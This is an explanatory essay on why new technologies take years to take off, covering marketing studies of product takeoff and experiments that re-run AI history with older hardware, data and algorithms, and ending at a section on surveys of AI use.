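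The researchers needed a rule for dating the takeoff because percentage growth is misleading when sales are tiny. A product that goes from 1,000 units to 3,000 may still not be taking off, while a much smaller percentage rise from a million units could be the takeoff. They drew a single curve showing the growth required at each level of sales, and dated the takeoff to the first year in which a product crossed it. The rule identified the takeoff correctly in more than 90 percent of cases.

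They used a hazard model to explain the timing. The hazard is the chance that a product takes off this year if it has not already. In the standard form of the model, the hazard for product i in year t is hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βzᵢₜ), where h₀ is a baseline that all products share, z describes the product's own circumstances, such as its price, and β is how strongly those circumstances matter. As an invented example, suppose a product has a 15 percent hazard every year. The model predicts takeoff in the first year that the chance of the product still not having taken off drops below half, which here is the fifth year. If a price cut doubles the hazard to 30 percent, the prediction moves to the second year.

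The 16 products introduced after the Second World War took off after six years on average, compared with 18 years for older products. At takeoff, the postwar products' price had fallen to 63 percent of its original level, and only 1.7 percent of households owned one. Many products took off when their price was near $1,000, $500 or $100.

The model's expected average error was 1.9 years for a forecast made at launch and 1.2 years for one made a year ahead, so a manager told that takeoff would come next year still had to plan for the year after. Even so, the forecasts were an improvement for managers, many of whom did not know that successful products usually had a takeoff.

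The link with price is harder to interpret because firms may cut prices when they expect to sell more, and larger sales can also make a product cheaper to produce. Golder and Tellis acknowledged this problem. They also suggested that complements might affect the timing of takeoff, but left them out of the model. A typical price cut does not by itself trigger takeoff. BellSouth cut the Simon to 67 percent of its launch price, close to the average for products at takeoff, and still sold very few.

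### More competing firms

In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, Agarwal and Bayus (2002) argued that the entry of new competitors explains takeoff better than price does. They studied 30 products introduced in the United States between 1849 and 1984, including industrial goods such as turbojet engines. Like Golder and Tellis, they dated takeoff to a dramatic rise in sales and used a hazard model. In every market, the number of firms began to rise before sales did.

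They think the first versions of a product are too primitive for most buyers, and that new firms improve it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* lists other ways competitors might help. Sewing machines needed shops to sell them, and cars needed roads and petrol stations, which are easier to justify when several firms are selling the product. Agarwal told the magazine that "Price itself is unimportant in causing sales in the market to take off". Turbojet sales, for example, rose while prices were rising.

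Golder and Tellis attribute takeoff to a product becoming cheap enough for people who already wanted it, while Agarwal and Bayus attribute it to the product becoming good enough to attract people who previously did not. A single product can rarely show which explanation is right. Personal computer prices fell by about 20 percent a year between 1974 and 1982, while the number of firms making the machines climbed to 93, so either explanation could account for the 291 percent rise in sales in 1982.

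Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, put falling prices and the entry of new firms into one model of the same 30 products. They found that new firms pushed prices down, but that rapidly falling prices discouraged further firms from entering. Once they allowed for this, faster price cuts went with slightly longer waits for takeoff. Their estimate for entry implies that the hazard of takeoff was about five times as high when new entrants' average yearly share of a market's firms was 10 percentage points higher.

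That figure is probably too high because it relies on the newcomers' share averaged over all the years before takeoff, and in a product's first year every firm is a newcomer. A product that took off after two years therefore has a high average almost automatically, while one that took 37 years has a low one. The order of events is better evidence, although firms might also enter because they expect demand to grow. Patent applications grew fastest before the number of firms jumped, which suggests that technical progress attracted the firms.

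Bayus and colleagues also give the dates for each product. Compact disc players took off after two years, cellular telephones after three, vacuum cleaners after 23 and electric blankets after 37. The table groups all 30 waiting times by launch date.

| Launched | Products | Shortest wait | Median wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1849–1941 | 15 | 4 years | 19 years | 37 years |
| 1946–1960 | 8 | 3 years | 9 years | 22 years |
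| 1970–1984 | 7 | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years |

The time from launch to takeoff seems to have become much shorter, as Golder and Tellis also found, but part of the drop may be an illusion because both studies miss recent products that were slow to take off. A product launched in 1984 that took as long as the electric blanket, 37 years, would have taken off in 2021, far too late for either study to include it. Slow products launched in 1915 had enough time to be counted.

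The list also omits products that never took off, which is selection on outcome again. Bayus and colleagues point out that anyone compiling it in 1925 would have called the vacuum cleaner a failure. They tested for this bias and found no sign of it, but their test could compare only successful products.

### Complements and the old technology

Neither account measures complements directly or pays much attention to the product customers already have. Adner and Kapoor (2016) based their explanation on both factors in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*. A new technology has a high emergence challenge if its complements need major work before customers can benefit from it. The old technology has a high extension opportunity if it can still improve a lot through better components or complements.

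They tested this on lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon chips. The machine shines light through a patterned plate, the mask, onto a wafer covered with a light-sensitive coating, the resist. The light source and lens are components of the machine, while the mask and resist are complements because the chip maker has to combine them with the machine.

Adner and Kapoor studied the ten new generations of chip-printing machines that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. For each, they counted the years from its first sale until its market share passed the old leader's. Every new generation could print finer detail than the one it challenged, which chip makers badly wanted, so ignorance or lack of interest cannot explain the slow cases.

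The researchers measured each generation's emergence challenge by counting articles in the main trade journal about problems with its masks and resists, and rated the challenge high if there were more articles than the average of 4.6. They measured the extension opportunity by calculating how much finer the old machines' printing became after the new ones arrived. Rating the challenge and the opportunity each as high or low gives four regimes. The researchers also interviewed 32 industry experts.

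| Emergence challenge (new) | Extension opportunity (old) | Regime | Predicted change | Years to overtake the old leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Creative destruction | Fastest | 2, 2, 4 and 5 |
| Low | High | Robust coexistence | Intermediate | 7 |
| High | Low | Resilience illusion | Long delay, then rapid | Never, never |
| High | High | Robust resilience | Slowest | 11, 11 and never |

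One of the eleven-year waits shows how the two forces combine. The width of the finest line a machine can print is k₁ × λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA depends mainly on the lens, and k₁ depends mainly on the mask and resist. In 1988 toolmakers introduced machines that used light of 248 nanometres (billionths of a metre) instead of 365. All else equal, this should have made lines 32 percent finer. But existing resists did not absorb enough of the new light, and chemists took years to develop one that did. Meanwhile, a new kind of mask let the old machines print lines of 350 nanometres instead of 500, a 30 percent improvement that nearly matched what the shorter wavelength offered.

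The makers' fight for survival was only one reason the old machines improved. Canon did choose to improve an older generation when its rival Nikon moved to a newer one, but in another case, research on lens materials for a new generation also produced better lenses for the old one. When a new generation was running late, the whole industry sometimes moved research money back to its predecessor so that chips could keep improving on schedule. A delay to a new technology can therefore lead to further delay, because the old technology has improved by the time the new one is ready.

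The results fit the predictions well for the seven transitions in which the new machines overtook the old leader, though one case of robust coexistence is weak evidence for that regime. The resilience illusion did not play out as predicted. Neither of its two technologies, X-rays and electron beams, ever rose rapidly, because a third technology with easier complements overtook the old leader first. Missing complements held electron beams back, and so did slow printing, which could take ten hours per wafer.

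Adner and Kapoor measured how much the old machines improved, which a forecaster would have had to guess because nobody could have fully known it when the new machines went on sale. The industry's own guesses were poor, even though it published shared technology plans. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that these plans often expected a new generation to become mainstream in three to five years, but that it usually took twice as long or never happened.

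### The smartphone and two uses of AI

Before 2007, the smartphone best fits the "robust resilience" pattern. Its emergence challenge was high because it needed fast networks, affordable data and useful software. Simpler phones were also improving quickly, with cameras, colour screens and lower prices. Sales of all mobile phones rose from 990.9 million in 2006 to about 1.15 billion in 2007, and roughly nine in ten were still simpler phones. If the strength of simpler phones had been an illusion, their sales should have stalled while buyers waited for smartphones.

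The regime changed as 3G networks, flat-rate data and app stores spread, and as simpler phones stopped improving in ways buyers cared about. By Gartner's count, 2013 was the first year in which smartphones outsold simpler phones. Japan had changed regimes earlier with i-mode, so a technology can be in different regimes in different countries. The classification is easier to make now than it would have been in 2003.

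Writing software with AI can illustrate the method, although nobody has tested this classification. Many complements already existed when the AI tools arrived. Code is text, programmers store it in shared archives, and automated tests can catch some mistakes. The old method, writing code by hand, has limited room to improve without AI. This combination points towards creative destruction. But if people must check every line, their time becomes a scarce complement, and the emergence challenge is higher than it looks.

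Hospital diagnosis looks more like robust resilience. An AI system may need access to patient records, a regulator's approval, and rules about who pays and who is liable for errors. Doctors can also keep improving their existing methods with better scanners, or use AI as a second opinion. Adner and Kapoor tested only technical obstacles, so their results offer little evidence on how long approval or liability rules would take. The new machines they studied were also better than the old ones from the first sale, whereas a hospital would have to establish this for each AI system.

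### Longer waits and different clocks

Time to takeoff also depends on the country where a product is sold. *Global Takeoff of New Products* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2008) compared 16 products in 31 countries and found that they took off fastest in Japan and Norway. The average time to takeoff differed substantially between rich and developing countries, and between products for work and products for fun.

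Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found much longer lags in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Hobijn inferred the lags by fitting a model to the growth of each technology's use, so the estimates depend partly on the model. The average also includes many poor countries, so it is a bad guide to how long adoption takes in the country where a technology is invented.

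*Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) found that the formative phase of an energy technology, the period of early use and experiment before rapid growth, commonly lasted about two decades. The start and end of this phase are matters of judgement, so the paper compared several ways of dating them. Power stations and similar equipment are expensive and last for decades, so their developers have fewer chances to learn from each version than makers of compact disc players had.

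In *The Long Nose of Innovation*, a 2008 article for BusinessWeek, Microsoft researcher Bill Buxton measured takeoff from a technology's invention in the laboratory. One of his examples is the computer mouse, which Douglas Engelbart and William English built around 1965. Xerox adopted it in the 1970s and Apple sold it with the Macintosh in 1984, but it became ubiquitous only with Windows 95, thirty years after the first one. Buxton concluded that any technology that will matter greatly in the next ten years is already at least ten years old. His examples are a handful of successes, so they cannot show which of today's ten-year-old technologies will matter.

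| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golder and Tellis | First sale | Sudden rise in sales | 6 years on average after 1945, 18 before |
| Agarwal and Bayus | First sale | Sudden rise in sales | 2 to 37 years, median 10 |
| Adner and Kapoor | First sale of a new generation | It overtakes the old leader | 2 to 11 years, or never |
| Bento and Wilson | Early use | Start of rapid growth | About 20 years |
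| Buxton | First working version | Everyday use | 30 years for the mouse |
| Comin and Hobijn | Invention anywhere | Adoption in a given country | 45 years on average |

Much of the disagreement comes from the two middle columns. The smartphone's history alone gives most of these figures, depending on the start and end dates. The Simon came out in 1994, ten years before the worldwide takeoff around 2004 and 19 years before smartphones outsold simpler phones in 2013. Buxton's own group at the University of Toronto described a multi-touch tablet in 1985, 22 years before the iPhone. Counting from the iPhone to 2013 gives only six years.

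How long adoption takes depends on where the count ends as well as where it starts. At takeoff, fewer than one household in fifty owned the typical product in Golder and Tellis's sample. In a later study of 30 product categories, Golder and Tellis (2004) found that sales then typically grew by 45 percent a year for eight years, which multiplies them almost twentyfold. A product that takes off six years after launch may therefore need about 14 years to reach the end of its rapid growth. Two forecasts could differ by eight years and both be right if one is for takeoff and the other is for mass use.

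### What a forecaster can take from the samples

Measuring takeoff time the same way for every product removes some of the disagreement, but the times still vary widely. Among Agarwal and Bayus's 30 products, all measured from first sale to takeoff, nine took six years or less and eight took 22 years or more. Someone who knows only that a new product will eventually succeed could reasonably give it an even chance of taking off within ten years, but could not responsibly predict the year.

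A long wait does not mean that takeoff must be close. Of the 30 products, 14 had not taken off after ten years, and their median wait from then was another 12 years. Most of these 14 dated from before the war, so the figure may be too high for a modern product. It may also be too low, because the sample leaves out every product that has disappeared or is still waiting to take off.

Knowing which complements a product needs can narrow the range of possible takeoff dates, mainly by ruling out early ones. Adner and Kapoor gave the example of cars powered by hydrogen fuel cells. They could not say exactly when such cars would succeed, but they could say that success was decades away, because someone first had to build a network to supply the hydrogen. If a product depends on a power line that will take six years to build, a forecaster can fairly safely rule out a takeoff in the next five. Takeoff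 could still come in the seventh year or the thirtieth, depending on what else the product needs and how much the old technology improves in the meantime.

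## Re-running AI's past to find what was missing

Sales records can show how long a technology took to take off, but they rarely show which missing part delayed it. For AI, researchers have tried to identify the missing part by running old programs on new computers and new designs on old computers.

### From the perceptron to ChatGPT

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to tell simple shapes apart. It learned by changing its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each input affects the output. *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) points out that these weights were electrical dials turned by motors. The machine had only one layer of adjustable weights, so it could not learn some very simple rules, such as whether exactly one of two lights is on.

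Networks with several layers can learn such rules, but training them requires working out which of their many weights caused a mistake. Backpropagation does this by tracing the error backwards from the output, layer by layer. It became widely known in 1986, and in 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a network that read handwritten digits from American mail. Banks later used successors to this network to read millions of cheques a day, but most AI researchers were working on other methods.

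They changed their minds in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a network called AlexNet in ImageNet, a contest to identify objects in photographs. With five guesses per photograph, AlexNet was wrong 15.3 percent of the time, and the next best entry was wrong 26.2 percent of the time. AlexNet was recognisably a bigger version of LeCun's network. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a design for processing text that compares all the words in a passage with each other at once. OpenAI used it to build GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and went on sale to selected developers in 2020, and then ChatGPT, which came out in 2022.

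The usual explanation for the long delay is that the ideas were sound but computers were too slow and data too scarce. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) notes that networks like AlexNet had existed for decades but lacked large datasets and fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds better algorithms as a third factor. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped invent several of the older designs, titled a section of his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had used the growth of computing power to predict when machines would match people. But chips, data and algorithms all improved over the same years, so the order of events can't show how much each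 one mattered.

### Rebuilding the digit reader of 1989

In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network to find out what 33 years of research would have added to it. The original had 9,760 weights. It learned from 7,291 images of digits, each 16 pixels square, and LeCun's team tested it on 2,007 others. Training took 23 passes through the images, which lasted three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop did the same work in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster.

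The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later and larger collection. He also had to guess some details of the network that the 1989 paper left out. His copy misread 4.09 percent of the test digits, compared with 5 percent for the original. He then added modern methods one at a time, without making the network bigger or slower to use.

| Version | Training images | Passes through them | Test error |
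|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, 1989 | 7,291 | 23 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 23 | 4.09% |
| + newer measure of error | 7,291 | 23 | 4.38% |
| + newer rule for adjusting the weights | 7,291 | 23 | 3.59% |
| + images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 60 | 2.19% |
| + parts of the network switched off at random during training | 7,291 | 80 | 1.59% |
| Karpathy's copy with more data | 50,000 | 100 | 2.74% |
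| All the modern methods with more data | 50,000 | Not given | 1.25% |

Modern methods alone removed about 61 percent of the copy's errors. Seven times as much data removed 33 percent, and the two together removed 69 percent. The gains overlap, partly because one of the modern methods, shifting images by a pixel, creates more training images. This substitute for the missing data produced the largest single improvement. With all the modern methods in place, the extra data prevented only eight more mistakes in 2,007 digits, a difference small enough to be luck.

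These results count against the usual explanation, at least for this network. LeCun's team could have cut the network's errors by more than half on the computer it had, if it had known how. The extra passes would have lengthened training from three days to almost twelve, which would have been inconvenient but possible.

But somebody had to discover the methods first, and faster computers made this much easier. A hundred experiments would have taken 300 days on the Sun workstation and take two and a half hours on Karpathy's laptop. Karpathy writes that a larger dataset would have effectively improved the network in 1989 without making the finished version slower, but training on more data would also have needed more computing. Training on 50,000 images a hundred times means showing the network five million images instead of about 168,000, which would have taken about three months on the workstation.

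Karpathy concluded that he would eventually have run out of improvements in 1989 without a bigger computer. Several important modern methods help only large networks, so he could not test them on one this small. Reading digits is also an unusually easy task, with ten possible answers and little variety in the images. A network with fewer than 10,000 weights can do it well, but no training method would make a network that size hold a conversation. The experiment therefore shows that better methods could have improved a product that already worked, but not that they could have made ChatGPT possible earlier. Readers can check the figures using Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), which turned the exercise into a set of lessons for students.

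### Would a transformer have helped on older computers?

A programmer who uses the name dbrll has trained a transformer on a PDP-11, a minicomputer from the 1970s. dbrll's *ATTN/11* describes the model, which has 1,216 weights and learned to reverse a string of eight digits. An early version would have needed about 6.5 hours of training. dbrll reduced this to five and a half minutes by choosing each layer's learning rate by hand and rewriting the program in the machine's own instructions. Hackaday covered the project in March 2026 in *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology*.

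The project shows that the transformer needs no mathematics or circuits that the 1970s lacked, but not that anyone then would have wanted one, since an ordinary program can reverse eight digits in a few lines. GPT-3 has about 144 million times as many weights as the project's model. dbrll also left out parts that larger transformers need, and used a modern computer to check that the design would work.

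Whether a transformer would have been useful depends on how its advantage changes with the amount of computing, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from.

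Researchers first took a small modern transformer and replaced one feature at a time with its older equivalent. Most features each cut the computing needed for training by less than half. Together, all the changes tested, including the switch to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicated each other.

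They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with size. They compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time. For each design they fitted the formula L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α). L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text, and C is the number of calculations used in training. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. A larger α means extra computing lowers the loss more.

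The transformer's α was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067. This sounds like a small difference, but C covers such a huge range that it becomes very important:

- At a loss that both designs reached with little training, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer.
- At a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much.
- With the computing budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the estimated gap was about 77 times.
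- With those of 2023, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer saved an estimated factor of 352.

By contrast, changes to the transformer's design after 2017 hardly altered α and helped small and large models by about the same modest factor. The other gain that grew with scale, a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, came from a better rule for dividing computing between a bigger network and more text. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total gain of about 3,360-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale.

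If we extend the formula's two curves down towards the scale of older computers, they meet at around 10¹³ calculations, and below this the transformer has no advantage. LeCun's workstation did roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ calculations in three days, so it would have needed more than a year to reach that point. This estimate is crude, because Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves only above 10¹⁶ calculations and used text instead of images. But it is consistent with Karpathy's experiment, in which a tiny transformer with about as many weights as the 1989 network couldn't match the older design.

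In 2012, by contrast, a laboratory that had somehow known about the transformer could have built much better language models with the GPUs it owned. AlexNet's two GPUs could do at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ calculations in six days, and at that scale an LSTM needs roughly thirty times as much computing as a transformer of the same quality. The models would still have been small. By a common rule of thumb, the best model size for 10¹⁸ calculations is about 90 million weights, around 2,000 times fewer than GPT-3 has.

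In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. From the results in the original transformer paper, they estimated that using the transformer for translation was equivalent to having 20 to 50 times as much computing power. They also tested several later changes on small models. The changes they had classed as independent of scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient, while those they expected to help large models made small ones worse. A researcher with little computing power might therefore have tried a good idea, seen it fail and reasonably given up.

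### How far to trust the large numbers

Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments, with models of at most 29 million weights, and extrapolated the results to budgets many thousands of times larger. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, called an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues show that the total gain of 3,360 is very sensitive to the difference between the two values of α. If that difference were 25 percent larger or smaller, the gain could be anything from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed where the experiments began.

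The LSTM may also have been at an unfair disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. Better training settings might narrow the gap. *Language Modeling on One GPU* describes how Stephen Merity, an independent researcher, used a single GPU to train an LSTM-like network that performed close to the transformers of its day. His network also used some attention, the mechanism that transformers use to compare words, so its results only partly support the old design.

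These doubts affect the size of the transformer's advantage more than its direction. The gap widened within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so the finding that the transformer gains more from extra computing is much more reliable than the figure of 352. If that finding holds at large scale, chips and ideas are not separate explanations for AI's delay, because the most important idea, the transformer, and large amounts of computing each achieved much less without the other.

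### Could an old supercomputer have done it?

Large computers existed long before 2017. In *GPT-2*, dynomight asks why nobody built OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 in 2005. Training it took about 10²¹ calculations. By November 2005, BlueGene/L, a $290 million American supercomputer built for nuclear weapons research, could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. At that rate, training GPT-2 would have taken about 41 days.

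The true figure would have been higher, since no program runs a supercomputer at its full rated speed. At a third of that speed, training would have taken about four months. The estimates dynomight collected for GPT-2's training range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ calculations. Even the highest would have taken less than a year at a third of full speed, so the project was physically possible.

A calculation for 2012 gives the same result at a higher cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* estimates that the type of GPU used to train AlexNet could have trained a network as large as GPT-4 in three months. This would have taken 16 million GPUs costing about $5 billion, compared with around $400 million for the GPUs actually used for GPT-4. The older GPUs would also have drawn almost four gigawatts of electricity, about as much as four large nuclear reactors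 produce. The simulator relies on guesses for some of the older GPU's properties, and nobody has tried connecting 16 million GPUs in this way.

For much of this period, the obstacle to getting enough computing power was therefore its price. Nobody would have paid it in 2005 because nobody knew what the extra computing power would make possible. dynomight contrasts this with the Moon landing, where engineers in 1961 understood the physics and could plan a route. Language-model researchers in 2000 did not know how to improve their models, what good ones would cost or how useful they would be. Cheaper chips let them find out through small experiments, and each good result attracted more money and people.

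Data was also a problem in 2005, and one of dynomight's readers doubted that there would have been enough text. GPT-2 learned from about eight million web pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had linked to and recommended. Reddit opened in June 2005, so hardly any of those recommendations existed yet. A team could have used books and newspapers instead, but would have had to digitise or license many of them. This makes it harder to argue that only the supercomputer mattered.

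### Did AI wait for data?

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, written for Edge in early 2016, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that a lack of datasets might hold AI back more than a lack of algorithms. He listed six breakthroughs and counted how many years before each one the key algorithm was published and the key dataset was released.

| Breakthrough | Years after the algorithm | Years after the dataset |
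|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet identifies objects in photographs, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The pattern is striking, but it is weak evidence. Wissner-Gross chose six famous successes in hindsight and left out datasets that led to nothing. He also had to choose the key algorithm for each success. GoogLeNet used a variant of a 25-year-old design, but it also used newer methods, and the years could just as well be counted from those. Cause and effect may also sometimes be reversed, because researchers often assemble a dataset once they think a problem is nearly solvable.

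The same method would make computers look like the bottleneck, because a third column listing the age of the hardware would also have small numbers. Deep Blue ran on hundreds of chess chips that IBM had designed for it, and GoogLeNet's builders had far faster machines than anyone had in 1989.

In 2016, Wissner-Gross suggested that existing algorithms and hardware might already be enough to produce human-level essays and exam results within a few years, given the right data. Language models did reach roughly that level, but they used an algorithm published the following year and far more computing than anyone had used in 2016. If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, reaching it with an LSTM would have taken hundreds of times more computing.

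A larger sample also points to a bigger role for algorithms. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* analysed about a hundred programs that classify the ImageNet photographs and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the available computing every nine months. Progress on this task continued for years after the dataset appeared, so the data alone did not produce it.

The best support for Wissner-Gross comes from Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, though their experiment covers only the years after the transformer. They took one published model-building recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Moving from 2019 data to 2025 data was equivalent to using 12 times as much computing, compared with 3.7 times for the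 same change in recipe.

Karpathy found that methods helped more than data, but he only added more digits of the same kind. Most of the gain that Patel and Han measured came from choosing better text, for example by training a program to recognise useful pages. Their gain from newer recipes was modest, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes to the transformer since 2017 added little at small scale.

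Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without much harm. They also think the main benefit of newer recipes is to stop very large training runs from failing, which an experiment with small models cannot measure. The choice of test also affects the results. One large collection that includes patents, computer code and legal opinions did worse than the older, smaller one, probably because the test questions were about ordinary English.

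Epoch AI reports that gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but scored much higher on a broad test of knowledge. OpenAI's computers of 2020 could therefore have produced a better model than GPT-3, but OpenAI may have lacked the training data. Developers now often train small models on the output of larger ones. If gpt-oss-20b was trained this way, part of its training data could not have existed in 2020, because nobody had yet built the larger model that produced it.

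### Good ideas and suitable chips

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) makes the fullest case that computers determined which ideas succeeded. A research idea wins this lottery when it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network, which needs huge numbers of identical multiplications. Ordinary processors are good at long sequences of varied instructions, but they spend a lot of time moving data to and from memory. GPUs do these multiplications well because video games need them too.

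Hooker describes how quickly the change reduced the hardware needed. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Software also mattered. Until the 1990s most AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Several companies and laboratories built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but the chips had no large market to fund improvements.

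Hooker compares successful ideas to the happy families in *Anna Karenina*, for which everything must go right and a single fault is enough to cause failure. This is the same idea as the last-block model. Her main example, neural networks, involves selection on outcome because they eventually succeeded. If an idea never succeeded, nobody can tell whether it lacked suitable chips or was bad. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

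One of her own examples shows the danger. She says Babbage never built his Analytical Engine partly because he could not get accurate enough parts, but the Science Museum's reconstruction of his Difference Engine makes this doubtful. She also describes capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising objects that runs very slowly on GPUs. They may have been held back by hardware, or they may be no better than the usual design. Since capsule networks run tolerably on ordinary processors, researchers could compare the two designs on small tasks and ignore how long each took.

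The transformer allows a test of this kind. It suits GPUs very well because it processes all the words in a passage at once, while an LSTM has to take them in order. Hooker's argument would suggest that the transformer won for this reason. But Gundlach and colleagues counted calculations rather than hours, so their comparison leaves out any advantage from keeping a GPU busy. The transformer still came out well ahead, so it didn't win by luck alone. Its fit with GPUs probably helped it to spread, but it also made better use of each calculation.

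### What ChatGPT added to GPT-3

GPT-3 had the transformer, the chips and the data, and businesses could build products with it from 2020. By March 2021, more than 300 applications used it, but it remained a tool for developers and enthusiasts. ChatGPT reached the general public within weeks of its release in November 2022. The two years between them provide a separate test of what was missing, because it was evidently not a new kind of model.

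GPT-3 had learned to continue text. If someone typed a question, it might answer, or it might add three more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Users got better results by writing the beginning of a document that a good answer would naturally continue, but this took practice.

OpenAI used preference training to reduce the problem. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the model on new requests, adjusting its weights so that its answers scored higher with the second network.

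OpenAI reported in early 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on human preferences to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times bigger. Training the full-sized version this way took less than 2 percent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. The judges were contractors whom OpenAI had hired and instructed, so their preferences may not match everyone's. But the results suggest that GPT-3 already had many useful abilities that most people could not easily use.

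Neither preference training nor a free chat page was enough alone to bring mass use. OpenAI made its preference-trained models the default for paying developers in January 2022, but the public barely noticed. In August 2022 Meta opened a free chat page in the United States for BlenderBot 3, a model about the size of GPT-3 that had learned mainly from example conversations. The chatbot drew attention mostly for its rude remarks about Mark Zuckerberg.

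| | Sold to developers | Free public chat page |
|---|---|---|
| Trained mainly on text or example conversations | GPT-3, 2020 | BlenderBot 3, August 2022 |
| Trained on people's preferences | OpenAI's models of January 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |

Only the combination took off. The simplest explanation is that each part made the other more valuable. A chat page encourages people to ask plain questions, which helps only if the model answers them well, and a model that can do this benefits most from a page anybody can use. But the table has only one product in each box, and the products differ in other ways. ChatGPT used a newer and better underlying model than GPT-3, and BlenderBot was available in only one country. OpenAI had also let people try its models on a web page with some free credit, so the difference in access was smaller than it looks in the table.

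The owner of a free page also had to be able to afford running it. OpenAI cut the price of its largest GPT-3 model from 6 cents to 2 cents per thousand tokens in September 2022, which suggests that running such models had become cheaper. Offering millions of people free conversations in 2020 would probably have cost far more per answer.

This part of AI's history best fits Altman's view of the Treo, because most of the technology was ready and a better product changed how many people used it. But product design explains only the ten months between preference-trained models going on sale and ChatGPT's release, out of the 33 years since LeCun's digit reader. OpenAI did not recognise that it had the winning product. It released ChatGPT as a "research preview", and the response surprised its staff.

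Studies that use computing power to measure AI progress almost completely miss the effect of training a model to follow instructions. Gundlach and colleagues point out that instruction training makes a model more useful without making its main training more efficient. By that measure, AI progressed very little between the models OpenAI sold in January 2022 and ChatGPT.

A proper re-run would have given a random half of ChatGPT's first visitors the original GPT-3 on the same chat page, then counted how many in each half came back. OpenAI could have done this in November 2022. It could still offer the old model today, but most visitors would now compare it with something better.

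## Surveys and workplace studies of AI use

Chatbots are already widely used, but Altman, Huang and the researchers who think essential parts are missing disagree about a larger change, in which people and firms reorganize their work around AI. The main evidence on this comes from surveys, which mostly show many people using AI for a small part of their work.

### How many people use AI

The most detailed American figures come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who survey about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 every three months. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The respondents belong to a commercial online panel, so they may be more at ease with new software than most people. The economists weight the answers to match official statistics, and their results agree closely with government surveys on pay and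 working hours. Their figures for ChatGPT also agree with a survey that sampled home addresses at random and included people without internet access.

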